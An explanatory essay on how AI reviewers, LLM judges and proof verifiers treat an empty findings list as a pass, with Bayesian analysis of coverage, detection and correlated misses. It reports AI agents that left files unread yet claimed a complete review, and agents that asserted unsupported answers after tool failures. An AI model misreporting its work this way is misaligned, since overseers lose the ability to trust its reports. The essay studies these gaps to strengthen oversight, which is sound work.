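# When "no problems found" counts as a pass: how review prompts and rubrics treat an empty findings list

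## What an empty findings list can mean

A findings list is the list of problems that a reviewer returns after checking a piece of work. In many review processes, a human or AI reviewer is told to report whatever is wrong, and the work passes if the list is empty. Software teams check code changes this way, and AI developers use the same method to check their models' answers and actions. However, a reviewer can return an empty list without having looked at the work at all.

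Three reviewers might receive the same piece of work, which has ten requirements. Reviewer A examines all ten and finds them met. Reviewer B can see the evidence for only six, which look fine, and reports no problems. Reviewer C also reports none, because its file access failed at the start and it saw no part of the work. All three return `{"findings": []}`, an empty list in JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data), so the work passes all three reviews.

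A, B and C are verifiers. A verifier is a person, a program or an AI model that decides whether a piece of work meets its requirements. A large language model that does this is usually called an LLM judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form as a function that takes the work and some accompanying context and returns a verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, those two inputs are all the evidence it has.

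The context often includes a rubric, a written set of criteria for the verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that operate a computer. Its rubric lists checkable requirements, some mandatory and some additional, and the verifier marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. A gate is an automatic rule that uses the verifier's output to let work proceed or stop it. The gate in the example passes the work if the findings list is empty. Gates can also be built into AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems and web browsers. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "completion gates", which send an agent back to check its own work when it tries to finish.

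When a verifier returns an empty list, each requirement is in one of three states: the verifier examined it and it is sound, the verifier examined it and missed a fault, or the verifier never examined it, so it may be sound or faulty. Coverage is the share of requirements the verifier examined, which is ten out of ten for A, six for B and none for C. The detection rate is the probability that the verifier reports a fault when a requirement it examined has one. How much an empty list should lower anyone's estimate of the risk depends on both numbers, but the list doesn't include them.

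A missed fault is harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing examination. A cannot tell whether all ten requirements are sound or whether it overlooked a fault in one of them, since both look to A like a completed check. But a file that failed to open usually leaves an error message, which C could pass on. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses labels close to the three states for the checks that coding agents run on their own work: a check exposes an error, supports a pass, or has no effective result because it did not finish or produced nothing usable. C belongs under the last label. B, however, would count as supporting a pass, because a narrow check that succeeds gets that label even if it leaves other requirements unchecked.

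### Why a verifier often sees only part of the work

An empty findings list often means that the verifier lacked the material it needed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI system what people usually pay to add a storey to a house. The system looked up three passages on the subject but replied that it could not answer from them. In three independent runs, a judge that saw only this careful, well-written reply found nothing wrong with it. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

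The same gap appeared on a larger set of labelled claims. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their prices differed by a factor of ten or more, but the best judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it. According to Kumar and colleagues, standard judge templates have no place for the instructions and policies the AI system had to follow, or for the tools it called.

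Code review has a similar problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff (the changed lines), with perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This approach is fast, but it often omits how the change interacts with the rest of the program.

Sometimes part of the material is cut before the model sees it. According to its documentation, the code review product Qodex truncates any diff over 200 KB, tells the model it has done so, and instructs it to focus on what it can see. It also notes the truncation in the footer of the review. In *Bugbot doesn't review full PR, only the last commit*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a change with 49 commits and 110 files for which the review bot summarised only the last commit. The user adds that in such cases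 the bot returns messages like "no issues found". This is one user's inference from the bot's summary, but it describes exactly reviewer B's situation.

Tools also fail, and agents handle some failures worse than others. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four AI agents over 2,100 runs. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, the agents gave no answer or reported the failure in 78.1% of runs and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3%. When the tool returned a truncated result that looked complete, they asserted such an answer in 38.3% of runs. Instructing the agents never to invent values helped when permission was denied but not when data was truncated, presumably because the agents had not detected that anything was missing.

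Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar split. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The agents in both studies were carrying out tasks rather than reviewing someone else's, so the percentages may not hold for reviewers. I still expect the same mechanism to affect reviewers, because one that receives half a file and no error message has little evidence that the other half exists.

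An empty search result resembles an empty findings list. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a service whose job-type filter does not recognise the word "internship". The service returns zero rows and a success code, as if no internships existed. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) notes that agents often mistake replies such as "No results found" or "Service under maintenance" for a correct final answer. A reviewer that searches for violations through such a tool will find none, even if violations exist.

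Finally, the verifier can't read everything that matters. You et al. give the examples of workspace files, database records, the state of the screen, the results of running code and live web pages. Unwanted side effects are often missed for this reason. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), judges of computer-using agents had only screenshots and action logs, and bad side effects were the type of failure they identified least often. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave judges the steps of 292 web tasks and the text of the final page, cut to 12,000 characters. One small model, Kev-4B, reported no side effects in any of the tasks at the standard threshold, although 19 had some.

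Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, states an exact condition for when a verifier can decide a requirement at all. Write $Px$ for what the verifier sees of a state $x$ of the work, and $O$ for the set of states that meet the requirement. The verifier qualifies only if, for every pair of states,

$$Px = Py \;\Rightarrow\; (x \in O \Leftrightarrow y \in O).$$

A verifier can certify a requirement only if any two states that look the same to it either both meet the requirement or both violate it. An inspector who cannot see inside a wall cannot certify that the wiring is safe, though it may well be, because good and bad wiring look the same from the room. Reviewer B is in the same position for four of the ten requirements.

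Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what happens when the condition fails. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handled every case correctly, and Mohammadi then inserted one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the final reply to the customer unchanged, so a judge that read only the request and the reply received the same input for the faulty and clean runs. In all 151 such pairs, it gave the same verdict with the same reasons. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but flagged the clean originals just as often. When given the full record and told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

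However, giving a judge access to evidence does not guarantee that the judge examines it. The judge with the full record also saw the final reply, which in one fault type contained an invented promise in one of four wordings. It flagged one wording every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 faults. The verdict is the same whether the judge read the promise and found it acceptable or never compared it with the record.

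### Where the information disappears

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, August 2026), a paper about the author's own software, calls a pass vacuous when a verifier accepts something although a check it should have made was absent, bypassed or empty of content. By this definition, C's pass is vacuous for all ten requirements and B's for four. A similar, older idea exists in formal verification, the mathematical checking of hardware and software, where *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" to work from 2001. For example, a rule that every request must eventually receive an answer holds trivially in a system that never produces a request. Formal verification has largely automatic tools for spotting such cases, but *Bounded Loops* finds no equivalent for the hand-written gates around AI agents.

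In the example, the difference between A, B and C can disappear in three places, the earliest of which is the instruction. An issue-listing prompt asks a verifier only for problems. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for programmers, contains a typical prompt for reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to the code): "Flag only actionable issues introduced by the pull request". C can follow that instruction exactly and return nothing. The guide's output format also requires an overall verdict and allows only two, "patch is correct" and "patch is incorrect". The format includes an explanation and a confidence score, which give C some room to mention the failed file access if it happens to do so.

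Deduction scoring starts at full marks and subtracts points for each fault. If full marks are 100, A, B and C all score 100, because the work loses no points for an unexamined requirement, just as it loses none for a sound one.

A gate that counts findings gets zero from all three reviewers, even if B adds a sentence about the four requirements it could not see. In the GitHub version of OpenAI's script, the step that posts review comments ends with a success code when the list is empty, and also when the output file is missing. The version for GitLab, another code-hosting service, stops with an error if the file is missing, so separating the two cases takes only a few words of code. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation of a managed review service, describes completed runs that always end as "neutral" and never block a change, whether the review was clean, hit an internal error or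 ran out of time. A human reader can see from the title which of these happened, but a program that reads only the conclusion cannot.

Because the loss can occur at any of these points, fixing only one of them may achieve little. For example, a better instruction that gets B to name the four unseen requirements doesn't help if the gate checks only the length of the list.

### Why people use issue lists all the same

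The main reason is attention. Trębacz and colleagues, who trained a code reviewer at OpenAI, deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy tool. They want each finding to be worth the trouble it causes, and their formula for its value amounts to

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding is right, $S$ the cost it saves if right, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. A correct remark about a typo can have negative value by this measure. Anthropic gives its customers similar advice, such as capping minor comments at five per review.

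Confirming each requirement that a pull request meets would add a lot of text. By October 2025, the OpenAI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Ten lines of "requirement met" on each would add more than a million lines a day, most of which would require no action.

A finding, by contrast, points to something a person or agent can fix. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model review the work of coding agents and return its findings for repair. This raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. These results are good reasons to keep the list of problems, but they concern only the findings a reviewer reports, as does every term in the formula above. A file the reviewer never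 opened does not change the sum, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

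## How much an empty list should lower the estimated risk

A clean review usually makes a fault somewhat less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the reduction. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault before review, $c$ the probability that the verifier examines the part where the fault would be, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the probability of a false alarm when the verifier examines sound work.

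If the work is faulty, the verifier reports the fault only if it looks in the right place and also notices it. That has probability $cd$, so the list is empty with probability $1-cd$. If the work is sound, only a false alarm can put anything on the list, so the list is empty with probability $1-cf$. The probability that work with an empty list is faulty is then

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{empty list}) = \frac{p(1-cd)}{p(1-cd) + (1-p)(1-cf)}.$$

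Suppose one piece of work in five is faulty ($p = 0.2$). Suppose also that, in the work it examines, the verifier detects 80% of the faults ($d = 0.8$) and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound pieces ($f = 0.1$).

| Coverage $c$ | Chance of an empty list if faulty | Chance of an empty list if sound | Risk after an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 95% | 13.6% |
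| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Reviewer A from the opening example is in the top row, and reviewer C is in the bottom row. Reviewer B saw six of the ten requirements, so the risk is about 12.1% if the fault is equally likely to be in any of the ten.

Better detection does little to make up for poor coverage. With $c = 0.5$, even perfect detection leaves the risk at 11.6%. A verifier that reads everything but catches only 53% of faults does equally well.

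The formula assumes that the work has at most one fault and that coverage is the same for faulty and sound work. If verifiers tend to skip long or awkward files, and those files tend to contain the faults, the real risk is higher than the formula's estimate.

AI reviewers often leave part of the material unread. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, where seeing a single line unique to a file counted as touching it. This figure does not measure $c$ directly, since a run might skip only one file out of many. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review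 missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. A log of what the verifier opened is therefore a better basis for estimating $c$ than the verifier's own account.

Research data can also include reviews with $c = 0$. Song (2026) audited the records of 900 AI review sessions for *When Does a Second Model Help?* and found fourteen failed calls, which had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. The original scoring had treated all fourteen as reviews with no findings. Eight came from one experimental condition, in which a small model reviewed work without seeing the requirements. Hiding the requirements appeared to raise that model's F1 score (a combined measure of faults found and false alarms avoided) by 3.0 points when the failed calls were excluded, but by only 0.9 points when they were counted as empty reviews.

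### Several clean reviews in a row

One response to an empty list is to run the review again, and some AI proof checkers accept a proof only after 5 or even 64 clean runs. This works very well if every run examines everything and the runs miss faults independently. In the example above, five clean runs at $c = 1$ lower the estimated risk to about 0.014%.

It works badly if all the runs share a blind spot, such as a file that none of them received. Faulty work then passes all $n$ runs with probability

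$$(1-c) + c(1-d)^n.$$

More runs shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first, so the probability never falls below $1-c$. At $c = 0.5$, the risk is about 13.6% after five clean runs, the same as after one. The judge in Kumar and colleagues' house-extension case likewise found nothing wrong in three runs because it lacked the retrieved passages each time. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) derive an equivalent limit for AI auditors built on the same model or tools as the system they audit. Adding more such auditors does not reveal faults that the shared parts hide from all of them.

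The risk falls over the first two clean runs, then rises. Sound work passes $n$ runs with probability $(1-c) + c(1-f)^n$, and putting both expressions into Bayes' theorem gives a risk of 13.6%, 12.6%, 12.7%, 13.1% and 13.6% after one to five clean runs. After twenty it is 18.2%, and it keeps rising towards the original 20%. A verifier that really examines the work and raises a false alarm one time in ten would probably have reported a problem by then, so a long series of empty lists is evidence that it isn't examining the work.

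Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police line-ups, among other cases. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agreed raised the probability that the line-up was biased and lowered the probability that the suspect was guilty.

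The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, had a shared blind spot of this kind. Ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons along the planned route and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) later put the chance of hearing a beacon within range at 0.77, after allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed one or both. The wreck was later found inside the area the ships had covered. A beacon recovered from it gave no signal even on a full battery, so further passes with the same equipment would probably have detected nothing either.

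For an earlier search by aircraft, Stone and colleagues assumed a 0.7 probability that most of the effort had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. If $q$ is the chance that an effective search misses debris from a given spot, the chance of finding nothing becomes $0.7 + 0.3q$, which has the same form as the expression for repeated reviews. They also drew a second map assuming that both beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. The 2011 search, guided by their analysis, found the wreck within a week.

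The two extreme figures in the reviewing example depend on how independent the runs are. The 0.014% figure holds only if every run covers all of the work and has an independent 80% chance of noticing the fault, while the 13.6% figure holds only if every run misses the same part of the work. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of examining the relevant part, faulty work would pass all $n$ runs with probability $(1-cd)^n$, where $c$ is the chance of examining that part and $d$ is the chance of then noticing the fault. Five clean runs would leave a risk of about 2.5%.

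### When verifiers miss the same faults

Runs can also miss the same faults without sharing a missing file, because some faults are harder to see. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved that treating repeated uses of one method as independent is always too optimistic if faults differ in difficulty. The blind spot is an extreme case. With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, a verifier misses every fault in the part it does not examine and 20% of those in the rest, so it misses 60% on average. If two runs were independent, both would miss the same fault 36% of the time. The correct figure is 52%, the average of 100% for the unexamined part and 4% for the rest.

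For two verifiers that each miss a share $m$ of faults, with correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the formula given by Ghanem and Al-Bander reduces to

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.2$, two verifiers both miss 4% of faults if their errors are independent and 20% if their errors coincide perfectly. AI judges fall well between those limits. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. Ten open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) had an average error correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two verifiers with $m = 0.2$ would both miss about 13% of faults instead of 4%. The 13%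 is only an illustration, because choosing between answers is a different task from hunting for faults.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to pick models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do accurate models. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in shared errors between pairs from the same company and pairs from different ones. In their tests, mixing strong and weak models provided more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel.

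Repeated readings can soon find few new faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI auditor read 110 faulty Python functions up to eight times each. One reading flagged 10.7% of them on average, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If the faults had been equally hard to find and the readings independent, eight readings would have flagged about 60%. After twenty readings by three groups of models, 57 of the 110 functions still had no flag.

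These faults were harder to find than most, because the functions had already passed one set of tests. For 44 of the 57, two AI raters also judged that the specification did not determine what the hidden tests expected. A verifier that reads only the specification and the code cannot determine this either, even with repeated checks.

The extra readings also flagged more of the sound code, 16.0% after eight readings and 36.0% after the pooled twenty. At the prior used here, $p = 0.2$, eight readings without a flag would lower the risk only to 17.2%, and twenty only to 16.8%.

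In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked three models to judge whether short circuit descriptions met their specifications, sampling each model five times per item. Each model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the items, and a majority vote never improved accuracy.

A second check of a different kind is more likely to catch what the first missed. Littlewood and colleagues show that two methods can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent, provided the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. In Song's results, two reviews by one model found 42.7% of 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. That is still below the roughly 64% that independence would predict from how many errors each review in the mixed pair found alone. Two reviews by the second model found nearly as many errors as the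 mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from the second model being a stronger reviewer.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to how much an empty list should lower the estimated risk. In the example, 80% of the work is sound, so a verifier that always returns an empty list without opening anything is right 80% of the time. The verifier with half coverage is right 84% of the time, and the one that examines everything is right 88% of the time. If only 5% of the work were faulty, the verifier that opens nothing would be right 95% of the time, and the one that examines everything 89.5%.

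Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, 20% of them violations. One caught only a fifth of the violations but raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 84%. The other caught a quarter, but its accuracy was 83% because it flagged a few sound items. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy. A verifier that always returns an empty list scores 50% on balanced accuracy, however rare violations are.

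Balanced accuracy still combines two errors with very different consequences. In Mahmud's test, which used equal numbers of faulty and correct designs, GPT-4.1 scored 70% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 66%. GPT-4.1 passed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 59% of the correct ones. Llama passed 26% of the faulty designs and rejected 41% of the correct ones. At $p = 0.2$, a design passed by GPT-4.1 would have about a 1% risk of being faulty, compared with about 10% for one passed by Llama. Llama flagged 74% of the faulty designs but named the defect in only 41% of them, so some of its apparent detections were false alarms about designs that happened to be faulty.

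Mahmud therefore recommends that evaluators always report both error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of faulty work that the verifier accepts ($1-cd$ in the notation used here), and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects ($cf$). Neither rate depends on how common faults are, but the risk after a pass does, so a team whose work has more faults than the test set needs to recalculate that risk with its own $p$.

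A verifier's error rates should be reported with its coverage, because two verifiers can have the same rates for different reasons. Suppose both pass 60% of faulty work and reject 5% of sound work. The first examines everything but detects only 40% of faults, while the second examines half and detects 80% of the faults there. After one empty list, the risk is 13.6% for either. After five, it falls to 2.5% for the first if its misses are independent, but stays at 13.6% for the second if it skips the same half every time. Telling them apart takes a record of what each one examined and a test with known faults. More runs or a better model may help the first, but the second has to examine the rest of the work.

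## Verifiers that are asked only to list errors

Several recent AI systems that write mathematical proofs check them by having a model search each proof for errors. If the search finds none, the proof passes. A verifier can reject a proof as soon as it finds one serious error, whereas a pass implies that every step is correct.

### The olympiad pipeline and its step log

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents such a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest that demands complete proofs. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as the verifier and writes a report of the problems it finds. The model revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five runs of the verifier.

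The verifier's prompt contains the sentence "Your sole task is to find and report all issues in the provided solution," but it requires more than a list of issues. The verifier must also write a step-by-step log of the solution, with a brief justification for each correct step and a detailed explanation for each faulty one. If it finds a critical error, which breaks the logic of the proof, it must skip the steps that depend on that error but still check any independent parts. If it finds a gap in the justification, it must assume that the step's conclusion is true and continue.

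The log would help to distinguish reviewers A, B and C in the opening example. B's log should have entries for only six of the ten requirements, and C would have nothing to log unless it made something up. Anyone who compared the log with the work could see the difference. Huang and Yang describe an optional step that reviews each reported issue and deletes the mistaken ones, but they describe no step that compares the log with the work before the system accepts a solution.

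The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, separately had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best. Human graders gave those choices between 21.4% and 38.1%. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

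These scores measure the whole pipeline, including the rewriting, and Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. But more runs don't help with an error that every run misses, and here the same model writes and checks the proof.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, did test the prompt on other models, changing only its output format. They compared it with a general-purpose prompt and with one from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of graded AI proofs. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments. One test used 429 expert-graded contest proofs. The published figures imply that about 22% of these proofs were sound, which gives these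 approximate error rates.

| Model | Prompt | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Olympiad pipeline | 0.4% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 9% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open Proof Corpus | 8% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | Olympiad pipeline | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B | General-purpose | 48% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | Open Proof Corpus | 40% | 9% |

Far fewer faulty proofs passed under the olympiad prompt than under the others, but the log may not be the reason. The general-purpose prompt also tells the model to review each step in sequence, yet Qwen3-30B still passed almost half of the faulty proofs with it. The olympiad prompt is also stricter, requiring the verifier to mark any solution with a gap in its argument as incorrect or incomplete. The many false rejections suggest that this strictness explains much of the difference, but the comparison cannot separate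 its effect from that of the log.

A strict prompt can also reject most proofs and still be poor at telling right from wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues ran a second test on solutions to problems with a known numerical answer, half of which reached the right answer. Qwen3-30B with the olympiad prompt accepted 15.5% of the solutions with the right answer and, by calculation, about 8% of those with the wrong one. A solution that passed therefore still had a 35% chance of having a wrong answer, down from 50% before the check. Some of the rejections were probably justified, since a right answer can rest on a poor argument, but all the solutions with wrong answers should have been rejected.

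Stronger models have the same problem on hard material. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 check 48 attempts at two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither a majority vote over five verdicts nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this. The majority-vote result is some evidence against the view that a few more runs will catch what one run missed. But it doesn't directly test the pipeline, where a single dissent in the final five runs is enough to block a solution.

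### Reported issues get a second check, clean reports do not

The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs, trained their verifier to find issues instead of relying on a prompt alone. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe it, the verifier summarises any issues in a proof and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and in the first version of the training the verifier earned the reward

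$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(1 - |s' - s|).$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the expert's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Shao and colleagues saw a weakness in this reward. If the expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave 0 earned the full reward even if the errors it listed did not exist. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported issues are real and whether they justify the score. The reward became

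$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

Under its instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, the meta-verifier does not assess positive remarks about a proof. If a report finds no errors, the meta-verifier must treat that conclusion as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Such a report, with a score of 1, then gets the top rating if its wording is accurate.

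This does little harm while an expert's score is available. If the expert gave 0 and the verifier gives 1, the middle factor of the reward is 0, so the verifier gets no reward regardless of the meta-verifier's output. The asymmetry matters more without an expert's score. As the proofs became harder to grade by hand, Shao and colleagues automated the labels as follows.

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times, independently.
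2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports issues $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis yields a confirmed issue, the proof gets the label 1. The remaining proofs go to human experts or out of the data.

An issue counts against a proof only if a vote confirms it, but nobody checks the clean reports that count in the proof's favour. If all $n$ analyses miss a flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled as sound. A later verifier that finds the flaw and gives the proof 0 then earns a reward of $1 - |0 - 1| = 0$, while one that misses the flaw earns full marks.

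How often this happens is unclear. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The asymmetry has a practical reason. A reported issue points to a particular step, so a second model can look at that step and decide. A clean report identifies no such step, so checking it properly means going through the whole proof again, which is roughly what the $n$ repeated analyses do. Still, the verifier's prompt requires it to discuss the key or doubtful steps and explain why the correct ones are correct. The meta-verifier could check those explanations, but its instructions exclude them.

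For the hardest problems, the finished system wrote many proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded its best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and for the others the model usually identified the real flaws. So 64 clean reports from this verifier seem to be good evidence that a proof of a contest problem is correct. The paper does not report how many faulty proofs also passed all 64, which is needed to calculate the remaining risk.

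*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives false-pass rates for a different set of proofs. It tested eleven models as verifiers on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, all of which experts had judged. Each model had to write a detailed assessment and fill in a list of errors, which the prompt says should be "empty if the proof is fully correct". A second model decided the verdict mainly from this list and treated an empty one as "correct".

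GPT-5.5 at its highest setting passed 27% of the faulty proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62%, and gpt-oss-120b passed 61%. The other two models rejected fewer than 5% of the sound proofs, while GPT-5.5 rejected 21%. Kong and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping proofs on which repeated runs of another verifier disagreed. The rates would presumably be lower on easier proofs.

The benchmark also scores the models' reasons, with the same asymmetry as DeepSeek's training. A model that rejects a faulty proof for the wrong reason loses part of the credit, which lowered the models' average score on faulty proofs by 12.3 points. If a model passes a sound proof, the instructions award full credit whatever its assessment contains. For ten of the eleven models, the score on sound proofs changed by at most 0.2 points when reasons counted. A verifier that returned an empty list without reading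 anything would score perfectly on the sound proofs. It would score zero on the faulty ones, because an expert had judged every proof.

The human experts, unlike the models, could flag a case as impossible to judge, for instance because the text was corrupted, a section was missing or the proof belonged to another problem. A model can mention such a difficulty in its assessment, but it can only list errors or leave the list empty. Kong and colleagues discarded malformed proofs before the test, so this probably had little effect on their results, but in everyday use nobody removes such proofs first.

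### Searching a proof piece by piece

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that AI systems can produce far more candidate proofs than experts can check, and that few of these proofs are sound on hard problems. An automatic filter should therefore remove as many faulty proofs as possible while rejecting very few sound ones. Their system, OSVerify, divides this work between a proposer, which searches for errors, and a validator, which decides whether each proposed error is real and serious.

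The proposer's prompt ends with the instruction "If the solution is correct, output an empty error list." The validator then examines each proposed error 16 times and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives:

$$s = \max_{e}\, P(\text{the validator labels } e \text{ substantial}).$$

OSVerify rejects the proof if $s$ reaches a threshold above zero. If the proposer lists no errors, Nie and colleagues set $s$ to zero, so the proof passes. A proof also passes if the proposer lists errors and the validator dismisses them, and the verdict is the same in both cases.

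The division of labour is based on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this with AUROC, the probability that a faulty item gets a higher error score than a sound one. gpt-oss-120b's AUROC rose from 0.68 on whole proofs to 0.90 on individual proposed errors, although another AI model supplied the reference labels for those errors.

To make the proposer's search more thorough, OSVerify splits each proof in half and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole proof. It calls the proposer once for each piece and combines the resulting lists. Every call includes the complete problem and proof, but the calls for halves and quarters ask the proposer to concentrate on that piece. If the proposer misses an error when reading the whole proof, it can still find it when checking the relevant half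 or quarter. Most of the benefit came from these two levels of splitting, and long proofs had more room to benefit than short ones.

Nie and colleagues use "coverage" for the probability that the proposer names at least one serious error when the proof is faulty. This is $cd$ in the previous section's notation, where $c$ is coverage as defined there and $d$ is the detection rate. Their results therefore show that splitting increases the product, but not which factor is responsible. The model may have been skipping parts of the text or reading them without noticing the errors.

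They compared OSVerify with voting, in which the model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table shows the share of faulty proofs that each method rejected using gpt-oss-120b, with each method limited to rejecting at most 5% of sound proofs.

| Test set | Faulty proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
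| Hard2Verify | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

In a separate comparison on Putnam100, increasing the number of whole-proof verdicts from 16 to 64 did not improve the rejection rate for faulty proofs, which fell from 41.4% to 39.7%.

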